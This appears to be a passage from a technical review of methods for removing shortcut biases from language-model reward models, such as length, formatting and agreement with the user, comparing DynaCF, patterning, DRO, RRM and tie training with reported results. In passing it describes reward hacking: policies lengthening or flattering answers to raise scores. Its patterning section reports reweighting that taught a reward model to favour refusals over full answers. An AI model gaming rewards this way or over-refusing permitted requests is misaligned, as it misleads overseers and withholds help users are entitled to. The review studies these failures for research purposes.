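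RM-Bench's splits allow a rough estimate of where the gains came from. Suppose again that content contributes a normally distributed amount to the margin, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the richer style adds s. Accuracy on Easy and Hard then determines both s and content's average contribution.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style, s | Content, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
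| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning, three-split target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
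| Gemma 2 9B, patterning, finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.43 | 0.49 |

By this estimate, patterning with the simpler target removed about two thirds of the style preference but slightly weakened the judgement of content. DynaCF reduced the style preference much less, and about half of its gain on Hard came from better judgement of content. Under Premise 3, a method should both reduce the style preference and improve the judgement of content, and neither method fully did both. A gain on Hard alone does not show which of these two effects occurred.

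Wang and colleagues also compared patterning with a cruder remedy, reweighting the pairs by length alone with weights on the same scale. The resulting model overcorrected, scoring higher on Hard than on Easy, and lost much more on RewardBench 2 than the patterning model did. Reweighting by length alone is close to what JTT would do if its identification model had learned only length. Patterning's own weights correlated only weakly with length (−0.23 between a pair's weight and the number of extra words in the chosen response).

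The weights seem to reflect something about the data. On average, patterning gave extra weight to pairs from OffsetBias, a collection built to counter style bias, even though the calculation did not include each pair's source. It gave less weight to pairs from Magpie Ultra, where an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. Those pairs looked reasonable to Wang and colleagues, and most of them helped the model. But they helped more on Easy than on Hard, so the target lowered their weights.

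Weights computed on Gemma 2 9B also raised scores on Hard by 16.0 points for the 2B model in the same family and 13.6 points for the 27B model. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A developer could therefore compute weights on a small model and reuse them within its family. Computing them for the 9B model takes about 2,000 GPU-hours before any retraining. SteerRM, which edits a trained model's internal state, needs no training and has a reported gain of up to 13.2 points on Hard.

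Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain on Hard partly reflects optimizing for the benchmark itself. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they also consulted it when choosing the target and strength.

### Where the information about the shortcut comes from

DynaCF and patterning have the best results on text, and both use information that the preference pairs do not contain. DynaCF uses rules that list the surface features to edit, and patterning uses RM-Bench's style splits. Neither needs a group label on each training pair, but someone must name the shortcut before the weights can be computed. If a reward model also favours answers that agree with the user, neither formatting edits nor a benchmark that varies only style will reveal it.

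Wang and colleagues suggest that patterning could handle biases that are harder to specify, for example by contrasting more and less sycophantic data. The developer would have to collect that data, which is much of the difficulty with sycophancy.

Reweighting with a trusted sample of good judgements requires less annotation than labelling groups. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn weights for training pairs that minimize a reward model's loss on a small target dataset. They train a model for some number of steps, calculate how the target loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more, and adjust the weights accordingly. A simple function of each pair's text representation can produce the weights, so the method can also weight pairs that arrive later.

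The training data were about 155,000 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The target was 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or checked automatically. On a separate test set of the same kind, the loss with weights was 0.578, 15% lower than without them. The best method for selecting a subset of the data reached a loss of 0.619.

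The weights worked much less well when the program looked only a step or so ahead, which Driss and colleagues suggest may explain some earlier failures. Like the DynaCF schedule, this result suggests that a brief stretch of training is a poor basis for judging a pair's value.

This method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but the target set of trusted comparisons has to be free of it. If longer responses also win more often in that set, a preference for length lowers the target loss, and the learned weights will preserve that preference. The reported improvement in target-domain loss could come from more relevant pairs, fewer bad labels or less reliance on shortcuts.

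### From pair accuracy to a trained policy

Accuracy on fixed pairs measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. A policy trained against the model searches for new responses with high scores, so a small remaining bias can have a large effect. Suppose the score is q + 0.25ℓ, where q is quality and ℓ is length, both in standard deviations and unrelated among the responses to a prompt. This model ranks 92% of random pairs correctly by quality, but its highest-scoring response out of 64 is on average 0.57 standard deviations longer than a typical one. Reinforcement learning can increase length further, because a policy can keep making its answers longer after it can no longer make them better.

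Pair accuracy also ignores the scale of the scores. With a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives a response the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Reweighting usually changes the scale of the margins, so a debiased reward model may train a different policy partly because it pushes harder or more gently. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale before and after any correction.

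The most encouraging evidence comes from the image experiments. For each question, Li and colleagues generated 64 answers with InternVL2-8B, the model their reward models were built on, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. GPT-4o then judged the selected answers on three benchmarks.

| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
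| VLFeedback, ordinary training | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary training | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary training | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine results. Ordinary reward models can be accurate on familiar pairs and still lower benchmark scores when used to select responses. The ordinary POVID model ranked 100% of its held-out pairs correctly, but selecting with it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6. The ordinary RLHF-V model ranked 87.0% of its pairs correctly, but selecting with it lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. However, best-of-64 is a mild search compared with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o may have its own stylistic preferences.

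Mandal and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, using the same radius for the reward model and the policy. At a radius of 0.1, scores on two unfamiliar datasets were higher than with standard training, rising from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT Bench. At 0.2, the best radius for the reward model, both scores were slightly lower than with standard training.

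Their RewardBench results for the policies are harder to interpret. The reward model with a radius of 1.0 had an average accuracy of 46.4%, but the policy trained with it scored 50.2%. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model, whose accuracy was 72.3%, scored 48.7%. Each policy score comes from a single run. The test counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and the probability of a text tends to fall as it gets longer. The test is therefore weak evidence of what answers the policy would write.

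Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to retest two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One correction estimates how the score rises with length and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers.

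The effect on the selected answers was mixed. The length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, in which Fein and colleagues removed a length direction, still improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 remedies. Five showed worse true performance in at least one setting. Another twelve had reported better performance on the policy's own responses, but too few side effects were tracked to rule out a new bias. For the remaining thirteen, the policy's performance was not measured. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

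The benefits of some corrections persist through reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, policies trained with a reward model regularized against length had higher win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Here too, the researchers had specified length as a shortcut.

Training a policy directly on preference pairs does not avoid the problem. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines DPO on data in which all the responses come from a single pair of language models. The policy's accuracy and margins on the training pairs rose, but its performance did not improve to match. Training accuracy differed by about 27% between this data and data from a larger pool of models with a judge, which the paper attributes to systematic signals other than the intended preference. If one model always writes the chosen response,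 the policy can learn to recognize that model's style.

The published results for DynaCF and patterning concern fixed pairs. Liu and colleagues say they have not tested reward models used in interactive training, and Wang and colleagues measure success on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. On the Hard split for code, the model reweighted by patterning was right only 29% of the time, so a policy trained on coding prompts might still earn a higher score for a wrong answer by making it longer or adding more formatting.

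## Features that are partly valid

Premise 5, that the shortcut is not part of quality, often fails in preference data. Length is one exception, and agreement with the user is another, because a response that agrees with the user is correct whenever the user is.

### Four relations between a feature and quality

A feature can predict the label even if changing the feature would not change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of restaurant reviews in which people tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" does not change the reviewer's opinion. Conversely, suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "isn't disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the opinion on its own,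 yet changing either one reverses the opinion.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to measure how changing a feature affects the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example that has it would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" has high necessity, because removing it often reverses the meaning, but low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues count both features as spurious because neither determines the label alone, but a good model should ignore only the director's name.

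A similar test for reward models is to edit one feature of a response and ask whether a careful judge would now rank the pair differently. There are four cases.

- The feature is irrelevant. The edit changes nothing, and good responses don't generally have more of the feature.
- It accompanies quality. The edit changes nothing, but good responses tend to have the feature anyway.
- It helps up to a point. More of it improves the response at first and later makes it worse.
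- It helps in some contexts. The same edit improves one response and spoils another.

| Feature | Irrelevant | Accompanies quality | Helps up to a point | Helps in some contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | a longer synonym | a correct proof may need many steps | explanation, until the question is answered | the user wants detail, not one sentence |
| Formatting | dashes or dots as bullets | careful writers also organize their text | headings, until every sentence has one | a list suits a recipe but not a condolence letter |
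| Agreeing with the user | "Great question" | users are often right, so correct answers often agree | acknowledging the user's point, until it becomes flattery | the user is right |
| Refusing | hardly applies, since a refusal withholds the answer | a careful model may refuse more and also make fewer errors | withholding dangerous details, until nothing useful is left | the request is harmful |
| Expressing confidence | "I think" or "I believe" | people who know the answer tend to state it plainly | plain statements, until real doubts go unmentioned | the answer is correct |

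Most features fit several columns, so length can't be classified the same way in every pair. Forty extra words can be padding in one pair and contain the step that makes the answer correct in another, but a program that counts words assigns both pairs to the same group.

Zhao and colleagues found that a reward model's score rose almost in proportion to answer length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. This pattern would be expected if length improved answers only up to a point, and a ten-token answer to an open question is often inadequate. But the curve shows scores rather than quality, so it doesn't show how much of the early rise is deserved.

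Zhao and colleagues' correction penalizes any correlation between the score and the fitted curve, so it also removes any part of that correlation that was deserved. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which the longer response won and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the others. They argue that the drop doesn't mean the model judges worse, because a biased model gets the first kind of pair right for the wrong reason. That is true only of pairs in which length was not real evidence of quality, and those pairs can't be identified from the accuracies. In best-of-8 sampling, the corrected model selected shorter answers and its win rate rose from 73.8% to 76.4%, so the correction did more good than harm in that test.

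### One upweight factor in two domains

Suppose a correctly labeled dataset is split equally between requests for explanations and quick factual questions. The longer response is better in 80% of the explanation pairs and 40% of the factual pairs, so it wins 60% of the time overall. A developer who knows only this total might give 1.5 times as much weight to the pairs in which the shorter response won.

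| Domain | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Shorter wins, weighted by 1.5 | Longer response's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 80 | 20 | 30 | 73% |
| Factual questions | 40 | 60 | 90 | 31% |
| Both | 120 | 80 | 120 | 50% |

The total is now balanced, but a reward model that can tell the domains apart learns 73% and 31%, which is wrong in both. By the formula used earlier for flipped labels, if the longer response wins with probability p in some context, an upweight factor λ changes its margin to

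log(p / (1 − p)) − log λ.

The last term does not depend on the context, so a factor of 1.5 subtracts 0.41 from the log-odds in every context. This lowers the margin, which was already correct in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.98 for explanations and from −0.41 to −0.81 for factual questions.

If length were its only evidence, the model would still favour the longer explanation and the shorter factual answer. The error matters when the content favours the other response. Suppose the content of a longer factual answer adds 0.6 to its log-odds. The correct margin is +0.19, but the reweighted model gives −0.21 and picks the worse response.

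A uniform shift is exactly right when annotators add the same bonus to the log-odds of every longer response. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 73% and 31% of pairs, and the bonus is 0.41. Annotators would then prefer the longer response in 80% and 40% of pairs, as before, and a factor of 1.5 would undo their bias. The preference data are identical in the two cases, so no one can tell from them whether the factor repairs the reward model or damages it.

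Other methods also miss the correct values when the labels are right. The table gives the probability that a model would assign to the longer response based only on the domain and which response is longer.

| Training | Explanations | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (correct here) | 80% | 40% |
| JTT, factor 1.5, first model knows only "longer is better" | 73% | 31% |
| JTT, factor 5, same first model | 44% | 12% |
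| JTT, factor 1.5, first model has learned the pattern in each domain | 73% | 50% |
| LfF with q = 0.5, using its starting weights | 69% | 27% |
| Group DRO, pairs grouped by length only | 73% | 31% |
| Group DRO, pairs grouped by length and domain | 50% | 50% |
| CVaR DRO with α = 0.4 | 50% | 50% |

Even with domain labels, group DRO removes a correct preference, because it makes the model perform equally well on the rule and its exceptions in each domain.

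Joshi and colleagues found a similar limit in experiments on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to sentences so that it usually went with one label. Their necessary features were negation and word overlap between the two sentences. Balancing the data and removing the feature from the network's internal representation are both effective for irrelevant features. For the necessary ones, balancing did not make accuracy equal across the feature's values, and removal significantly hurt performance. Balancing makes "!!" independent of the label, as it would have been without the artificial bias. But negation always affects meaning, so a model has to learn how it combines with the other words.

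Necessary features also complicate testing. Swapping a director's name should leave the prediction unchanged, but removing "not" should change it, so the tester has to keep "not" and change something else. That other change may introduce a new difficulty. The same RoBERTa model was tested on two sets of sentence pairs that share many words but where one sentence does not follow from the other. It scored 93.6% on pairs from its usual dataset and 56.2% on pairs from a specially built test, which also required grammar that was rare in training, such as passive constructions. A test of sycophancy has the same problem if the questions the user gets wrong are also harder.

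As the upweight factor grows, training approaches using only the pairs in which the shorter response won. Lu, Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 27,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). The resulting policy scored 6.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 43.8% after training on the full dataset and 37.9% after training on 27,000 pairs in which the longer response won.

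Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to DPO, which adds up a term for every token and so underrates a short chosen response. When they compared equal numbers of tokens from both responses, the score on the shorter-chosen pairs recovered to 33.9%. So most of the damage came from DPO's training formula, which ordinary reward models don't use. The corrected method still scored higher with the full dataset, at 44.1%, but that dataset is also larger.

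### Patterning and short refusals

Patterning reweights pairs to trade a higher loss on RM-Bench's Easy split for a lower loss on its Hard split, and its simpler target contained no information about domains. For some of the benchmark's safety prompts, the correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. Length is therefore real evidence of correctness on these prompts, and a reward model that learns to penalise long responses will start to favour refusals.

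Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall by 44.1 points on the Easy split of these prompts, from 96.3% to 52.2%, and by 16.8 points on Normal. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, so a developer who looked only at that split would have seen an improvement.

To find the cause, they searched the training data for refusals, using phrases such as "I must decline". In 3,466 pairs, only the rejected response was a refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The reduction was concentrated in 2,112 pairs in which the chosen answer had more than twice as many words as the refusal. Their average weight was 0.27, and 27.3% of the weights were negative. Since the program swaps the responses when a weight is negative, it trained the model to prefer the refusal in about 577 of these pairs. In pairs whose chosen answer was no longer than the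 refusal, the average weight was 1.07.

Length accounted for only about 60% of the reduction. Wang and colleagues estimated this by comparing the 2,112 pairs with others that had similar differences in length but no refusal. The remaining 40% was specific to pairs with a rejected refusal.

They then reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training.

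| Training | Easy, requests to answer | Normal, requests to answer | Hard, all domains | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler target | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Simpler target, 2,112 weights restored | −13.3 | −4.5 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Finer target | −1.7 | +1.0 | +10.2 | −4.3 |

Restoring the weights of less than 3% of the training pairs removed about two thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on Hard. This is good evidence that those pairs were the main cause, though other pairs must account for the remaining 13.3 points.

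The finer target sets separate goals for each domain, so the calculation accounts for what length means for each kind of prompt. It gave the 2,112 pairs about the same range of weights as the rest of the data and nearly eliminated the loss, but it came with a larger drop on RewardBench 2.

Wang and colleagues could find the failure because RM-Bench separates requests a model should answer from requests it should refuse. JTT would create a similar imbalance if its first model had learned only to prefer longer responses. That model would correctly rank every pair in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal, so those pairs would stay out of the error set and lose influence relative to the upweighted ones. Without a similar breakdown by type of request, the developer would have no reason to look for those pairs.

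### Overcorrected length and confidence

Curating the data can also go too far. For example, Fein and colleagues found that the newer reward models underrated long correct solutions. The older DeBERTa model had the opposite bias. It picked the correct solution at chance rates when that solution was concise, but often picked it when it was padded.

Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to a reward model's scores when correctness is held fixed. This differs from wanting scores to be uncorrelated with length, and the two standards can require opposite corrections to the same model. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, so removing the correlation would mean making the model favour length less. But Fein and colleagues class it among the newer models that penalize verbosity, and their correction made it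 favour length slightly more, raising the correlation to 0.31.

They also measured the effect of removing too much of a partly valid feature. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would prefer high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on the others. The table gives the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness as the strength of removal increases for the internal directions associated with confidence. A strength of 1 removes the directions completely, and 1.5 goes past complete removal.

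| Reward model | No removal | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, which already used confidence more sensibly. The best removal strength therefore depends on how much of a model's preference for confidence is justified, and finding it required questions with known answers.

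### Human judges as the standard

If people prefer longer or better formatted answers to some degree, a reward model that ignores these features fails to represent their preferences fully. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how strong such preferences are in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. They then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

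People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred it in 60.1%. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models did in 47.5%. The reward models overvalued both features, but a model that never chose the longer version would also disagree with people in about a third of pairs.

For formatting, by contrast, the reward models preferred the more structured version about as often as people did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This suggests that the models' strong preference for structure was largely justified, at least for these questions. A developer who compared the models only with the training data might have concluded that they exaggerated a mild imbalance, because in a sample of that data, responses with list formatting beat those without it 65.5% of the time.

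Bharadwaj and colleagues take the human rate as the target and try to approach it by adding training pairs in which the rejected response was rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference for longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2% and the preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%. Separate training against structure and sycophancy seemed to overcorrect. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that both increases could be due to chance.

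The human rates have limits as a standard. The rewriting prompt asked for a longer response with nothing else changed, so the 33.7% rate measures a preference for padding and is little evidence about answers that are longer because they contain more. Reward models and humans can also have similar overall rates while making different individual choices. They preferred the sycophantic version at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of those pairs.

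People can also be wrong. They chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and a developer may not want a reward model to copy those choices.

### Conditional and unconditional invariance

*Beyond Reward Hacking* tests two ways of making a reward model less dependent on a named feature. Both sort the responses into bins, for instance by length, and penalize the model when the distribution of its outputs differs between bins. The unconditional version compares the bins across all responses, while the conditional version compares them separately within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones.

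The difference matters when the feature is correlated with quality. For example, suppose a perfect judge gives 1 to the better response in each pair and 0 to the other, and annotators choose the longer response in 60% of the pairs in each of two datasets. In the first dataset, all the labels are correct. In the second, the longer response is better in only half the pairs, but annotators wrongly choose it in a fifth of the pairs where the shorter one is better.

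| | Correct labels | Labels biased toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 60% | 50% |
| Longer response wins | 60% | 60% |
| Average score of longer and shorter responses | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Average score of longer and shorter chosen responses | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.83 and 1.00 |
| Version that penalizes the perfect judge | unconditional | conditional |

If the labels are correct, the unconditional penalty discourages the judge from scoring longer responses higher on average, even though they are better more often. If the labels are biased, the conditional penalty pushes the judge to score long responses that won undeservedly as highly as short ones that deserved to win. To choose the right version, a developer has to know why longer responses win and can't learn that from the 60% figure.

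The sycophancy experiment in *Beyond Reward Hacking* resembles the case with correct labels. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, for 92.7% of test prompts, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. The unconditional penalty lowered this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty lowered it to 19.8%.

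In the published prompt template, the user always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The conditional version's apparent success shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but the experiment does not test whether the policy stops agreeing with users who are wrong.

Neither version was consistently better in the other experiments. One set of experiments used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The next table averages the published results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy covers only reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how strongly the concept sways the model's prediction.

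| Reviews | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conditional | Accuracy, unconditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, conditional | Bias, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The conditional version had the lowest bias on all three datasets. On IMDB, however, its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that barely uses the text can show little bias. In a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, where lower scores are better, the unconditional version averaged 0.058, the conditional version 0.084 and ordinary training 0.121. *Beyond Reward Hacking* leaves the reasons for these differences to future work.

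### Which aim each method pursues

A developer could want a reward model to ignore a feature entirely, depend on it as much as human judges do, or ignore it only when quality or context is the same. These aims give different results whenever the feature is partly valid. Each training method favours one of them, usually implicitly.

| Method | Implicit aim |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | the same dependence as in the annotators' labels |
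| JTT and LfF | less dependence on whatever the first model used, with no safeguard against reversing it |
| CVaR DRO | similar losses on all pairs, which removes any preference that has many exceptions |
| EIIL, and XRM with group DRO | no dependence on whatever the first model used |
| IRM with recorded environments, and ZIN | only dependence that is stable across environments |
| DynaCF | no effect of surface edits when the content stays the same |
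| Patterning, simpler target | less dependence on style, averaged over all prompts |
| Patterning, finer target | less dependence on style within each domain |

A feature can be valid without being stable across environments. In the two-domain example, length is useful evidence in both domains, but a model that cannot recognize the domain has to give it up to satisfy the IRM penalty. If the model can recognize the domain, it may keep both preferences.

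DynaCF comes closest to requiring independence given quality, because it compares versions of a response with the same content. But its rules must define which edits are superficial. Removing a list from a recipe may make it harder to follow, and removing "I'm not sure" from a doubtful answer makes the answer misleading.

The developer has to choose the aim because the preference data are compatible with more than one. Eisenstein argues that no one can meaningfully define a spurious feature without knowing the task. *Beyond Reward Hacking* concedes this in a footnote, which defines "true" causality as whatever the method's user believes to be true.

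For length, the developer might decide that padding should never raise the reward but requested detail should. The decision about refusals depends on which requests count as harmful, and the decision about agreement depends on whether the user is right. Annotators can apply such decisions if the developer writes them into the labelling instructions, and users can report whether the results suit them. But nobody can make such a decision about an unidentified feature, and label-free methods seemed most useful for those features.

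## Methods that supply the missing information

Preference pairs alone cannot show which predictive features are shortcuts, so a method needs other information to remove the right ones. DynaCF gets this information from editing rules, and patterning gets it from RM-Bench's style splits. Other methods use pairs of equal quality, a description of quality, a list of shortcuts, new labels, or a rule about which responses fit a prompt. Some of these can also weaken shortcuts that nobody has named, which makes them direct alternatives to just-train-twice.

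### Responses borrowed from other prompts

The easiest source of extra information is the dataset itself. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new pairs by giving a prompt responses that were written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one that was not, and two responses written for other prompts tie. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, six of which are ties. A long response from another prompt now loses to a short one that answers the question, so length predicts the label less well.

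Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This selection resembles JTT's error set, but the labels come from a rule, so a large error is less likely to be due to an annotator's mistake.

With Gemma-2-9b-it and about 700,000 original pairs, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on Chat-Hard but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on Reasoning. The effect on policies was larger. After DPO on responses ranked by the reward model, the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from the pairs with one relevant response.

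RRM assumes that a shortcut does not depend on the prompt. This is reasonable for length, or for a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response:". The assumption fails for sycophancy, because a response borrowed from another prompt can hardly agree with an opinion its author never saw. Agreement with the user therefore still predicts which response wins. A network could also learn to ignore length only when both responses are off-topic, and still prefer longer responses everywhere else.

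### Pairs of equal quality

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use ties between relevant responses. Their method, tie training, follows from an analysis of how a linear model acquires a shortcut. For one quality feature and one shortcut, here length, their solution reduces to a short formula. Let b_q and b_ℓ be the average amounts by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length. Let v_q and v_ℓ be the averages of the squared differences, and k the average product of the two differences. If margins are small, the best weight on length is

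2 × (v_q × b_ℓ − k × b_q) / (v_q × v_ℓ − k²).

A reward model can put weight on length for two reasons. Chosen responses may be longer on average, so b_ℓ is not zero. Length may also be correlated with quality, so k is not zero. Some of the weight that belongs to quality then goes to length, even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

The two channels can reinforce or offset each other. Suppose v_q and v_ℓ are both 1, b_q is 0.5 and b_ℓ is 0.2. The weight on length is then 0.40 if k = 0, zero if k = 0.4 and −0.31 if k = 0.6. The two terms cancel exactly whenever labels depend only on quality and length differences are on average proportional to quality differences. A preference for length therefore persists when length predicts the label better than its link with quality can explain, or when the model's features capture quality imperfectly.

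The formula does not include the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small neural network that received a scrambled mixture of quality features and shortcuts. At test time, they reversed the correlation between the shortcuts and quality. Accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in other features, and picks the chosen response in each at random. The expected loss on such a pair is

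−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. Quality contributes nothing to the margin of a tie. Training can therefore lower this loss only by reducing the weight on the other features, and nobody has to know what those features are.

The size of the reduction depends on the share of ties, t, and on how much they vary. Let r be the mean squared shortcut difference in the ties divided by the same quantity in the ordinary pairs. Under the paper's simplest assumptions, the shortcut's weight falls to at most

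(1 − t) / (1 − t + t × r)

of its former size. With 30% ties, that is 70% if the ties vary as much as ordinary pairs do (r = 1) and 32% if r = 5.

In the neural network experiment, when a quarter of the training pairs were ties and the training set was large enough, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. The accuracy gap between shortcut-aligned and shortcut-opposed pairs narrowed from about 70 points to 45, so the model still relied heavily on the shortcut.

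A second experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data. On a test set that reversed this correlation, accuracy was 64.2% after training without ties and 86.7% after training with them. Accuracy on the original distribution stayed at 92%. Ties between hotels whose irrelevant features differed less raised accuracy on the reversed test only to 77%.

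Moya and colleagues knew exactly what determined quality in these tasks, so they could construct the ties accordingly. For real preference data, someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good, and that judgement can contain the shortcut. Suppose a judge gives as much credit for 100 extra words as for one point of quality. In the pairs that this judge calls equal, the longer response is one point worse for every 100 extra words. Pushing the reward margins on these pairs to zero trains the reward model to make the same trade-off. Ties from careful annotators can correct a bias that only hurried annotators have, but not one that both groups share.

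According to Moya and colleagues, near-ties also work, so the judgement needn't be exact. They leave open how to produce ties in large numbers. If a developer suspects certain features, a program or a language model can vary them while preserving the content. If the developer doesn't suspect any particular features, they suggest pairing responses across prompts, much as RRM does, but this relies on RRM's assumption again.

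### Choosing which ties to use

A tie doesn't change the model if its margin m is already zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that the gradient from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.46 at 1 and 0.91 at 3. This is one reason the method selects ties by the size of their margins.

Training on a tie can also increase overall reliance on shortcuts, because when the tie changes the weight on one shortcut, the ordinary pairs cause the other weights to shift. A second selector estimates this net effect for each tie from its gradient, the curvature of the loss and a separate set of ties. It takes far more compute than ranking by margin, but did no better on the hotel task and did worse on a task with emojis.

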